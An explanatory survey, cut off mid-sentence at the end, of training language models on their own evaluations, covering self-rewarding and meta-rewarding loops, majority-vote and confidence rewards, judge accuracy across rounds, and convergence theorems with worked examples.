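# Training language models on their own noisy and biased evaluations

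## How a model is trained on its own evaluations

Self-rewarding training is a way to improve a language model using the scores it gives its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question and scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated model answers and scores in the next round. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons for this approach in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers). Human labels are expensive, and reliable ones become hard to get once models match or exceed the experts in a field.

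If a model gives a wrong answer a high score, training on that score makes the model more likely to repeat the answer in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this on a single question, where a common wrong answer earns the reward and makes up a larger share of the model's answers each round. Still, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, note that rewards of this kind often recover most of the improvement that known correct answers would have brought, though some runs improve and then collapse.

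When a model is trained in a loop on its own evaluations, its answers can stop changing once they match whatever it favoured at the start, even if those answers are not correct or desirable. A proof or training curve showing that the answers stop changing therefore does not necessarily show that they are correct or desirable.

### One round of the loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the version that is easiest to follow. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The loop therefore did not start from nothing. After that, a round went like this:

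1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the manner of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt. It drew its words at random according to their probabilities, so the four differed.
3. The same model read each answer together with a written grading instruction, which awarded up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It wrote a short justification and then a score.
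4. The answers with the highest and the lowest score formed a pair. Where the two scores were equal, the researchers dropped the pair.
5. A training step on these pairs (3,964 in the first round, 6,942 in the second) produced the updated model.
6. The updated model took over both jobs, answering and scoring, for the next round.

The last step is unusual because it changes the scorer as well as the model, whereas a learned scorer ordinarily stays fixed while the model trains. Yuan and colleagues reported that the scoring improved along with the answers.

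In step 3, the same answer could get different scores on different readings, so Yuan and colleagues took three readings and averaged them. Averaging reduces random error but not systematic bias, which favours the same kind of answer each time, for example by giving any long answer a higher mark.

Researchers call the model in its role as producer of answers the *policy*, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

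$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A *judge* is a model that reads an answer and scores it. When the policy itself does this, it is a *self-judge*.

### Turning scores into an update

Most methods share one objective. It rewards high scores and charges a price for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

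$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and the subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts probability on text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps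 the answers varied. The first reason looks weaker under self-reward, because the reference is an earlier state of the same model whose mistakes are a concern. The penalty therefore limits movement towards the truth as much as movement away from it.

An invented example shows how the update rules use scores. The prompt is "Pens come in packs of 12. A school needs 100 pens. How many packs must it buy?" The correct answer is 9, because eight packs hold only 96 pens. The model produces four answers, which the self-judge scores. Answer A has tidy working but rounds down to 8, and it gets 5 points. Answer B is 9, with almost no explanation, and gets 4. Answer C reaches 8 through muddled working and gets 2. Answer D is 1,200, from multiplying instead of dividing, and gets 1.

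*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses only the best and the worst, so the pair is A preferred, D rejected. B, the one correct answer, plays no part. Rafailov and colleagues' insight was that the objective above can be solved on paper for the best policy, and that the solution, turned round, expresses the reward difference between two answers through the policy's own probabilities. Training can then skip the separate reward model and minimise one loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

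$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $h(y)$ is positive when the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.693. If training multiplies the probability of A by 1.5 and halves that of D, then with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.640. The loss would be the same whether the scores were 5 and 1 or 3 and 2, and it is not affected by the fact that A is wrong.

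*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses all four answers. It compares each reward with the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage, with a cap on how much any one update can change. The self-judge's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.58, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The table below gives the resulting advantages. Its last two columns show what the same four answers would have received under two other rewards, one that gives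 1 for matching the group's most frequent answer and one that gives 1 for matching the correct answer.

| Answer | Self-judge's score | Advantage from that score | Advantage from the most frequent answer (8) | Advantage from the correct answer (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8, tidy working | 5 | +1.26 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| B: 9, terse | 4 | +0.63 | −1.00 | +1.73 |
| C: 8, muddled | 2 | −0.63 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
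| D: 1,200 | 1 | −1.26 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

On this prompt, the self-judge raises the probability of a wrong answer most, but it also raises that of the right answer. The vote lowers the right answer's probability. This prompt was deliberately chosen as a bad case. Wilson and colleagues point out that when the most frequent answer is correct, the vote and the answer key give identical rewards, so the two kinds of training differ only on prompts where the vote is wrong. Each update also sums over many prompts (256 in their main runs), so the damage from one wrong label depends on the other prompts in the batch.

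*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rewards are the same. Suppose the vote supplies the reward and 15 of 16 answers agree. The one that differs gets an advantage of −3.87, while each of the others gets +0.26. If the differing answer is correct, the strongest single push in the group is against it. Once all 16 agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

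Use of the KL penalty varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and, in its iterative version, reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits drift within each iteration but not in total. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations drop the penalty. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) dropped it in its GRPO comparison runs to let the policy move away from its starting point. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, found that removing the penalty easily led to training collapse, and that a $\beta$ of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

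### Three sources of self-reward

The reward and the update rule are separate choices. Yuan and colleagues fed written scores into DPO, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) feeds votes into an online form of DPO, which samples new answers as the policy changes. Others use votes or probabilities in GRPO. The source of the reward, whether written scores, votes or probabilities, probably affects where the training loop ends up more than the update rule does.

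A **written judgment** is the score from step 3, where the model reads the answer as text and grades it against stated criteria. This works for essays and advice as well as arithmetic. The judge can also mark down the answer the policy produces most often, as it did with answer C.

**Agreement among samples** needs no grading instruction. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each question, took the most frequent final answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the 64, with reward 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is the *majority-vote reward*, a slightly loose name because the most frequent answer can win without more than half the votes, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. In the pen example it had exactly half. The method needs a short final answer that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics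 but can't be used for most open-ended writing.

A *confidence reward* is calculated from **the model's own probabilities**. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary are from even at each token, averaged over the answer. They put this number into GRPO's advantage formula in place of a correctness check. Other versions reward the probability of the whole answer, or low entropy, where entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. None of these rewards depends on what the answer means. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) caution that a more probable answer is not necessarily correct.

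Terms in the literature blur these distinctions. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, labels its reward "LLM-as-a-Judge", the usual name for written grading, but defines it as the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current policy, which involves no grading. Theorems about that reward are therefore about confidence, and applying them to a model that reads and marks its answers requires a further argument. He et al. are more careful. They analyse votes and confidence, and explicitly leave general self-rewarding methods like Yuan's out of scope.

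### From internal to external reward

*External supervision* is reward information that does not come from the model being trained. How external the supervision is depends on whether the reward changes when the policy changes, and whether the scorer and the policy are likely to make the same mistakes.

Votes and confidence are the most internal reward signals. They are almost completely *coupled* to the policy, because both are computed from its current distribution and any change in the policy changes the reward at once. A written self-judgment is somewhat less tightly coupled, because grading an answer is a different task from producing it, but the same parameters do both.

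A frozen reward model is one step further removed from the policy. It is a separate network, trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and it stays fixed while the policy trains. It may still resemble the policy, since, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers often build both from the same fine-tuned model. A separate AI judge may be more distant or hardly more distant, depending on the judge chosen. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a fixed judge to write grading criteria from a source document and apply them to the policy's answers, so at least the document is outside evidence. *EvoRS* (2026) uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to score a 4-billion-parameter policy from the same family. Whether such related models share blind spots has to be measured.

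Human feedback shares no parameters with the policy. Checks that use a known solution, a set of program tests or a proof checker are the most independent of the policy. A confident tone might sway a human reader, but it does not affect a comparison with an answer key. He and colleagues stress that such checks also keep their quality as the policy improves, because a compiler's result does not depend on which model wrote the program.

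An external reward is independent of the policy, but it can still be noisy. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of mathematical reasoning steps that trained annotators marked with care. Yang and colleagues add that test suites can be incomplete, and that a proof checker can certify a formal statement that fails to capture the original problem. With an external reward, however, the policy's current errors do not directly become the next round's reward, as they can when a model evaluates itself.

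This scale differs from one the surveys often use, which sorts methods by how much human work they need. Yang and colleagues' five-level ladder puts a model's confidence and the result of running a program on the same level, because neither requires a person to grade each answer. He and colleagues likewise count compilers among "unsupervised" rewards, though they then separate intrinsic rewards from external ones. A model's confidence and a program's result are close to opposites in how they affect the stability of a self-rewarding loop.

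### What counts as good behaviour

A "good" answer can mean more than one thing here, and a training loop may improve answers in one sense but not another. It can mean a correct answer, which researchers measure against a key, or an answer that people prefer, which they measure by comparisons, often judged by another AI model instead of people. For instance, Yuan and colleagues' model improved in such comparisons but showed no such gain in mathematics and logical reasoning.

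It can also mean *safe conduct*, such as refusing to help with a crime. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, followed three small models, of 1 to 4 billion parameters, through 500 steps of training with two methods that use problems or signals the models generate themselves. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests before training and about 70–75% afterward. The reward did not give credit for refusals, so training did nothing to preserve them.

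Self-evaluation is hard to blame for the decline in safety. One of the two methods, Absolute Zero, gets its correctness reward from an external program that executes code. When *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) replaced its reinforcement learning with plain imitation of the data the method had generated, the safe rate was lower, at 52.25% compared with 63.5%. Many kinds of further training, including training on harmless material, seem able to make a model refuse less, and a self-judge with no safety criterion would not detect the change.

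Most of the evidence on self-rewarding loops concerns correctness, largely in mathematics. To tell whether a self-assigned reward is wrong, a researcher needs the right answer to compare it with, and every mathematics question has one. Developers have the most reason to want a self-judge for advice, essays and moral judgment, but these tasks have no answer key, so the size of the reward error is in dispute.

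## Whether the judge improves along with the model

A self-judge that starts out inaccurate would be less of a worry if it became more accurate as training went on. Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding training because they expected this to happen. A frozen reward model sets a ceiling, because the policy cannot learn any distinction that the reward model fails to make. A judge that learns along with the policy might escape that ceiling. The argument runs as follows:

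1. Grading an answer against written criteria is itself a case of following instructions.
2. Each round of training makes the model better at following instructions.
3. The improvement carries over to grading, even though the rounds contain no training in grading.
4. Each round therefore starts with more accurate scores than the last, and in time with better scores than a frozen judge could give.

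Yuan and colleagues called this a kind of "virtuous circle", but added that it probably saturates in practice. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the judge gets better at telling apart the policy's current answers, which change every round. A judge could become more accurate on a fixed test and still get worse at telling the policy's newest answers apart.

### Grading as instruction following

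The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the grading instruction. Yuan and colleagues tried two instructions on the same model, which had so far learned only from human-written answers. With the instruction that adds up points for relevance, coverage and other qualities, the model ordered pairs of answers as human annotators had in 65.1% of cases. The other instruction also used five grades, but described each as a level of quality to choose from. With that one, agreement was 26.6%, and the scores ran slightly against the human ranking (rank correlation −0.18). This fits the idea that grading is instruction following, but it also makes the judge's accuracy look fragile. The 38-point difference in agreement is far larger than any change from later training in the study.

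General skill at following instructions also did not prepare a model well for grading. When the loop started from a model that had seen no grading examples, the model did not always follow the scoring format and mostly gave scores of 4. DPO cannot use pairs with equal scores, so the first round had only 541 training pairs instead of 3,964. The models from this loop still improved, but they ended up far behind those from the loop that started with grading examples.

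Adding grading examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began. This step accounted for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained over the whole study. A model had written the scores and justifications in the examples, but the researchers kept only those whose ranking matched the human ranking, so the self-judge began with external supervision.

### What two rounds of training improved

Yuan and colleagues measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Their Llama 2 70B model won 9.94% of comparisons before training on its own scores, 15.38% after one round of DPO on them, and 20.44% after a second. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found the same trend.

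The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552 over the same two rounds. AI judges tend to favour long answers, and the researchers acknowledge that length may explain some of the rise in the win rate. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers suspect that their prompts contained too few reasoning tasks, and that the training mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. The model got better at following instructions in the sense that GPT-4 and a few humans preferred its answers, but it's not obvious that this would help it grade mathematics.

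The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4%, then to 81.7%. Hardly any of the training data in these rounds resembled grading, so this is the study's best evidence that improvement in answering carries over to judging, but it is fairly weak. With 541 test examples, chance alone could shift each figure by about 1.7 points, although testing every model on the same examples makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The share of the judge's full-mark answers that humans also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. The test answers also came from a fixed public collection, so the figures do not measure how well the judge graded the policy's own, newer answers.

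### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from the complaint that this loop trains the policy and leaves the judge's improvement to chance. The remedy is to give the same model another role, that of a *meta-judge*, which judges the judgments. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and first trained it on the grading examples from Yuan and colleagues. A full round then went like this:

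1. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times.
2. The average scores produced pairs of answers for training the policy, as before.
3. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose eleven scores varied most, since this was where the judge seemed least certain.
4. The model compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, and chose the one that applied the grading instruction more accurately.
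5. The judgments with the best and worst records formed another DPO pair, which trained the judge.

The researchers expected the meta-judge to favour one judgment over another because of its position, so they showed it each pair in both orders and gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. For example, if the judgment listed first wins 60% of the time, a win from the first position counts 0.4 and a win from the second counts 0.6.

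They handled length by treating answers with similar scores as equally good. Among the answers near the top score, the shortest becomes the preferred one, and among those near the bottom, the longest becomes the rejected one. A parameter $\rho$ sets how wide the top group is:

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min} \;\le\; \text{score} \;\le\; S_{\max}$$

In the earlier pen example, the scores were 5, 4, 2 and 1. In the last round $\rho = 0.4$, so the top group runs from 3.4 to 5. It contains the tidy wrong answer A and the terse correct answer B, and B becomes the preferred answer because it is shorter. The preferred answer is correct only by luck, because the rule doesn't take correctness into account.

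After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Plain self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the meta-judge. The length rule kept answers close to their starting length, at an average of about 2,000 characters by the end. When the researchers switched the rule off for the last round of plain self-rewarding, the raw win rate rose by 0.7 points and the length-adjusted rate fell by 0.8.

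The meta-judge soon developed a bias toward higher scores, preferring the judgment with the higher score in 63% of cases at first and 98% one round later. Training on those choices made the judge more generous, raising its average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The measured position bias also grew, from 44% to 68%, despite the weighting. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and trained only the policy in the last two.

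### Judging one step at a time

Judging a whole mathematical solution is hard because one bad line can invalidate an otherwise good solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions had an agreement of only 0.32 with human evaluation, but agreement was 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step.

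They therefore had the model judge its own solutions step by step. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair of them. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all the candidates tie, the model goes back a step and tries again.

This loop also started from external supervision, and a lot of it. To teach the model to judge steps, the researchers used about 4,200 comparisons on which OpenAI's o1 agreed with a model trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled set of reasoning steps.

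Over three rounds of step-level self-rewarding, the 72-billion-parameter version improved from 55.9% to 60.6% on average across six mathematics tests. With ordinary self-rewarding, which scores whole solutions, it rose from 57.1% to 58.7% and then fell to 55.8%. This contrast is less clear than it looks, because about four fifths of the step-level gain came from two competition tests with 30 and 40 problems, where one more correct answer raises the test score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. However, the 7-billion-parameter version also gained more from the step-level method, 4.4 points against 1.2.

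### Judge accuracy round by round

All these studies tested the self-judge after every round. The table gives the share of comparisons on which it agreed with the reference labels. "Start" is the model after it had learned to grade and before any self-reward.

| Experiment | Reference labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 70B | Human rankings | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | – | – |
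| Plain self-rewarding in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, 8B | Human rankings | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| With the meta-judge, 8B | Human rankings | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Outside models | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.2 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B | Outside models | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.6 | – |

Only the original study shows the judge improving steadily, and it stopped after two rounds. The 8B judges were no better after four rounds than at the start, with no sign of a lasting upward trend. Their test set had 190 prompts, so differences of two or three points may be chance.

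Whether the judge improved over the last two rounds with the meta-judge depends on who checks it and on which answers. These rounds test fairly directly whether better answering makes for better judging, because the researchers trained only the policy. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.7% to 39.4%, while the judge's agreement with humans fell from 66.6% to 63.0%. The researchers attribute the fall to the judge having adapted to the model's own answers, which differ from the human-written ones in the test. Some evidence supports this. When each judge picked the best and worst from a set of answers by the original Llama model, its agreement with GPT-4 kept rising, from 61.6% after the second round to 64.5% after the fourth.

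The accuracy of the step-level judges hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues see a pattern in which it rises, falls and rises again, but the 72B judge's score changed by only one to three items per round on a 500-item test. The policy still got better at mathematics. A policy can gain from a self-judge that doesn't improve, as long as the judge can already recognise steps that are better than the policy's usual ones.

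More recently, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, in both orders. The model being trained was also the judge, so the judge changed at every training step. The paper then tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. On pairs where the judge gave a clear verdict both before and after training, its agreement with people went from 82.4% to 82.2%. The share of pairs on which it gave no clear verdict, usually because its choice changed when the order did, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

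The same training made the model more consistent when it answered questions but less consistent when it judged, even though both roles use the same parameters. On hard moral choices, reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. As a judge, it became more sensitive to order, with reversals rising from about 30% to 38.5%. This shows that more consistent answering doesn't automatically lead to more consistent judging, though the improvement might transfer in other settings, since this was one small model on one unusual task.

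### Fewer differences to judge

Progress can also slow when the judge hasn't got worse, because the answers become harder to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers in each round. The gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the answers also became more similar.

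The slope of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The square brackets contain the change that would make the preferred answer more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, these changes nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations, so it goes to zero when that distance does.

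The paper describes the outcome as collapse, which seems too strong for its results. The plain self-rewarding model's win rate on AlpacaEval still rose in every round, from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, it peaked in the third round. The gap may have shrunk because the answers became more alike, or because the self-judge became worse at finding the best and the worst. The similarity measurements favour the first explanation but don't exclude the second.

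Their fix keeps the preferred and rejected answers distinct by taking them from different stages of training. The rejected answer comes from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. The preferred answer can come from a temporary "future" model, made by training the current one a step further. Two rounds of this took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary method. Using only the old rejected answers for four rounds gave 29.1%, so most of the benefit came from them. On a 70B model the advantage was under one point, or about three after adjusting for length.

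The quality of the judge still mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judging model, the 6B version did about as well as the self-judge and the 13B version did clearly better. By contrast, in *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model of only 1.5 billion parameters that judged itself came close to the results it got with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. The method turns a judge's verdict into a much denser reward, which may make training less dependent on a strong judge.

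### Judges that kept improving

Some judges improve over several rounds, and in these cases the researchers trained the judge directly instead of relying on training in answering to improve its judging. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on 15% of the human labels in a dataset, had it label the remaining examples, and retrained it on the labels it was most confident about. For Llama 3 8B on one dataset of human preferences, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% reached with all the human labels. The first pass added 4.5 points on average across their experiments. The second added the least, and in one case accuracy may have fallen, so the researchers switched to pairs that were harder to tell apart.

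*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports a similar slowdown for a judge of answers about images. The judge gained about 10% in the first of four rounds and about 3% per round over the other three. Neither study had a policy changing at the same time for the judge to keep up with.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) did use a changing policy, and they also compared a judge that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it, which is the comparison most important to the optimistic argument. One model writes difficult tasks, another answers them, and a separate reward model scores the answers. The researchers worried that a judge trained on its own scores would reinforce its own biases, so they based its training labels on how each answer was produced. An answer from the model trained to answer is labelled better than one from the model trained to write tasks,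 and an answer assembled from solved subtasks is labelled better than one written in a single attempt.

The frozen judge did as well as the learning judge for about three rounds. After that, its policy stopped improving, while the policy with the learning judge kept improving through the tenth round and finished 1.7 points ahead on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points ahead on open-ended ones. The learning judge improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, an independent test for reward models. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the more polished style, it improved from 85.1% to 89.9%.

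So a judge that learns can stay useful for longer than a frozen one, as Yuan and colleagues hoped, although here the improvement did not come from the policy's growing skill. The labels were far from perfect. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside check, preferred the answer assembled from subtasks in only 21% of the first round's pairs, and it preferred that answer in more than half of the pairs only from the fourth round on. The judge was also an existing reward model that already scored above 92%, so the result is little evidence about a judge that starts out poor. With a 3B Llama model as the policy, the whole method gained only 1.1 points.

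## What the convergence theorems prove

The experiments described so far ran for two to ten rounds. Convergence theorems describe where a loop would end if it kept running. For self-rewarding training, they prove that the policy puts more and more probability on its own preferred answer to each prompt, until it gives almost no other. Training therefore ends in a good answer only if the policy already preferred one before the loop began.

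Convergence to the model's preferred answer can still raise accuracy a lot. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the model's most likely answer is correct and has a probability of 50%. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong and has a probability of 40%, while the correct answer has 30%. A single sampled answer is then correct 42% of the time. If training moves all the probability onto the most likely answer, accuracy rises to 60%, although the model has learned nothing new. On each of the other 40 questions, ten sampled answers would have included the correct one 97% of the time before training, but never do afterwards. If the most likely answer were correct on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same training would lower accuracy from 36% to 30%.

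### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) named this process *sharpening* and gave it a theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They asked why training a model on its own output would help, when it cannot create information that the model lacks. Their explanation is that a model can contain a good answer that its usual way of generating text fails to find.

A model writes one token at a time, and the most likely next token does not always lead to the most likely whole text. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Divide" 60% of the time and with "Eight" 40% of the time. After "Divide" it has three equally likely continuations, so each full text has a probability of 20%. After "Eight" it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that text has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with "Divide" and misses the 36% text.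 Computing the probability of a given text is easy, but finding the most likely text is computationally intractable in the worst case. Sharpening uses the probabilities of given texts to train the model towards the most likely one.

Huang and colleagues' definition allows many kinds of self-reward, including written judgments, but their guarantees cover only the log-probability of the answer under the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. Write $y^\star(x)$ for that model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

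$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\,\big]\ge 1-\epsilon, \qquad y^\star(x)=\arg\max_y\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the new model must give the original model's most likely answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. In practice, a probability just above one half is enough, because greedy decoding then always returns that answer. The definition does not require the answer to be correct, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the most likely answer is useful.

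How much work sharpening takes depends on how often the original model produces its favourite. A text with a probability of 1% turns up about once in 100 samples. The *coverage coefficient* averages this waiting time over prompts:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient and to $1/\epsilon^2$. One simple method nearly achieves this: sample many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable, and fine-tune the model on those. A version of DPO has a similar guarantee, but only if the favourite is more likely than the runner-up by some minimum margin. (A variant that deliberately explores unusual answers can do with less coverage.)

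They also tested whether likely answers tend to be good ones. They drew 50 answers per question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat greedy decoding. On a set of mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. These results support the assumption for those models and tasks, but it could fail elsewhere, and the theorems do not depend on it.

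### The majority-vote update

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the reward comes from a frozen copy of the original model. He and colleagues analyse a loop in which the reward changes with the policy, using the majority-vote reward. Their derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective given earlier. For a fixed reward $r_k$, and with the current policy $\pi_k$ as the reference, the best possible next policy is

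$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}$$

where $Z_k$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With the majority-vote reward, the update multiplies the probability of every text that reaches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the rest alone, apart from the rescaling. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer, then

$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

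A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a wrong answer starts with a probability of 60%, the correct answer with 30% and a third answer with 10%. The odds of the wrong answer start at 1.5, and each round multiplies them by 2.72, to 4.1, 11.1 and then 30.1. Its probability rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97%, while the correct answer's probability falls from 30% to 15%, 6% and 2%. A correct answer that started at 60% would rise in the same way.

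This calculation resets the reference to the current policy before each round. If the reference stayed at the original model, every round would have the same solution, and the wrong answer's probability would stop at 80%. A fixed reference limits the wrong answer only when the penalty is strong. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, one full update multiplies the odds by about 72 billion, so the wrong answer would get nearly all the probability even with a fixed reference.

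### What the majority-vote theorem assumes

Real training usually takes one small gradient step per round instead of a full update. He and colleagues cover this case with a theorem that has two assumptions:

1. The majority answer is the same in every round.
2. Its probability increases at every step.

The theorem states that $p_k$ then converges to 1 geometrically at rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, so the share left to other answers shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step. In the limit, the policy keeps its original mix of wordings for the majority answer and drops all other answers.

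An increase at every step is not enough for this conclusion. A probability that goes from 60% to 65%, 67.5% and 68.75%, with each gain half the size of the last, rises forever and never passes 70%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption. It writes each step as a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance to the full update, and requires this fraction to stay above some minimum $\eta_{\min}>0$. Near the end of training, the share left to other answers then follows

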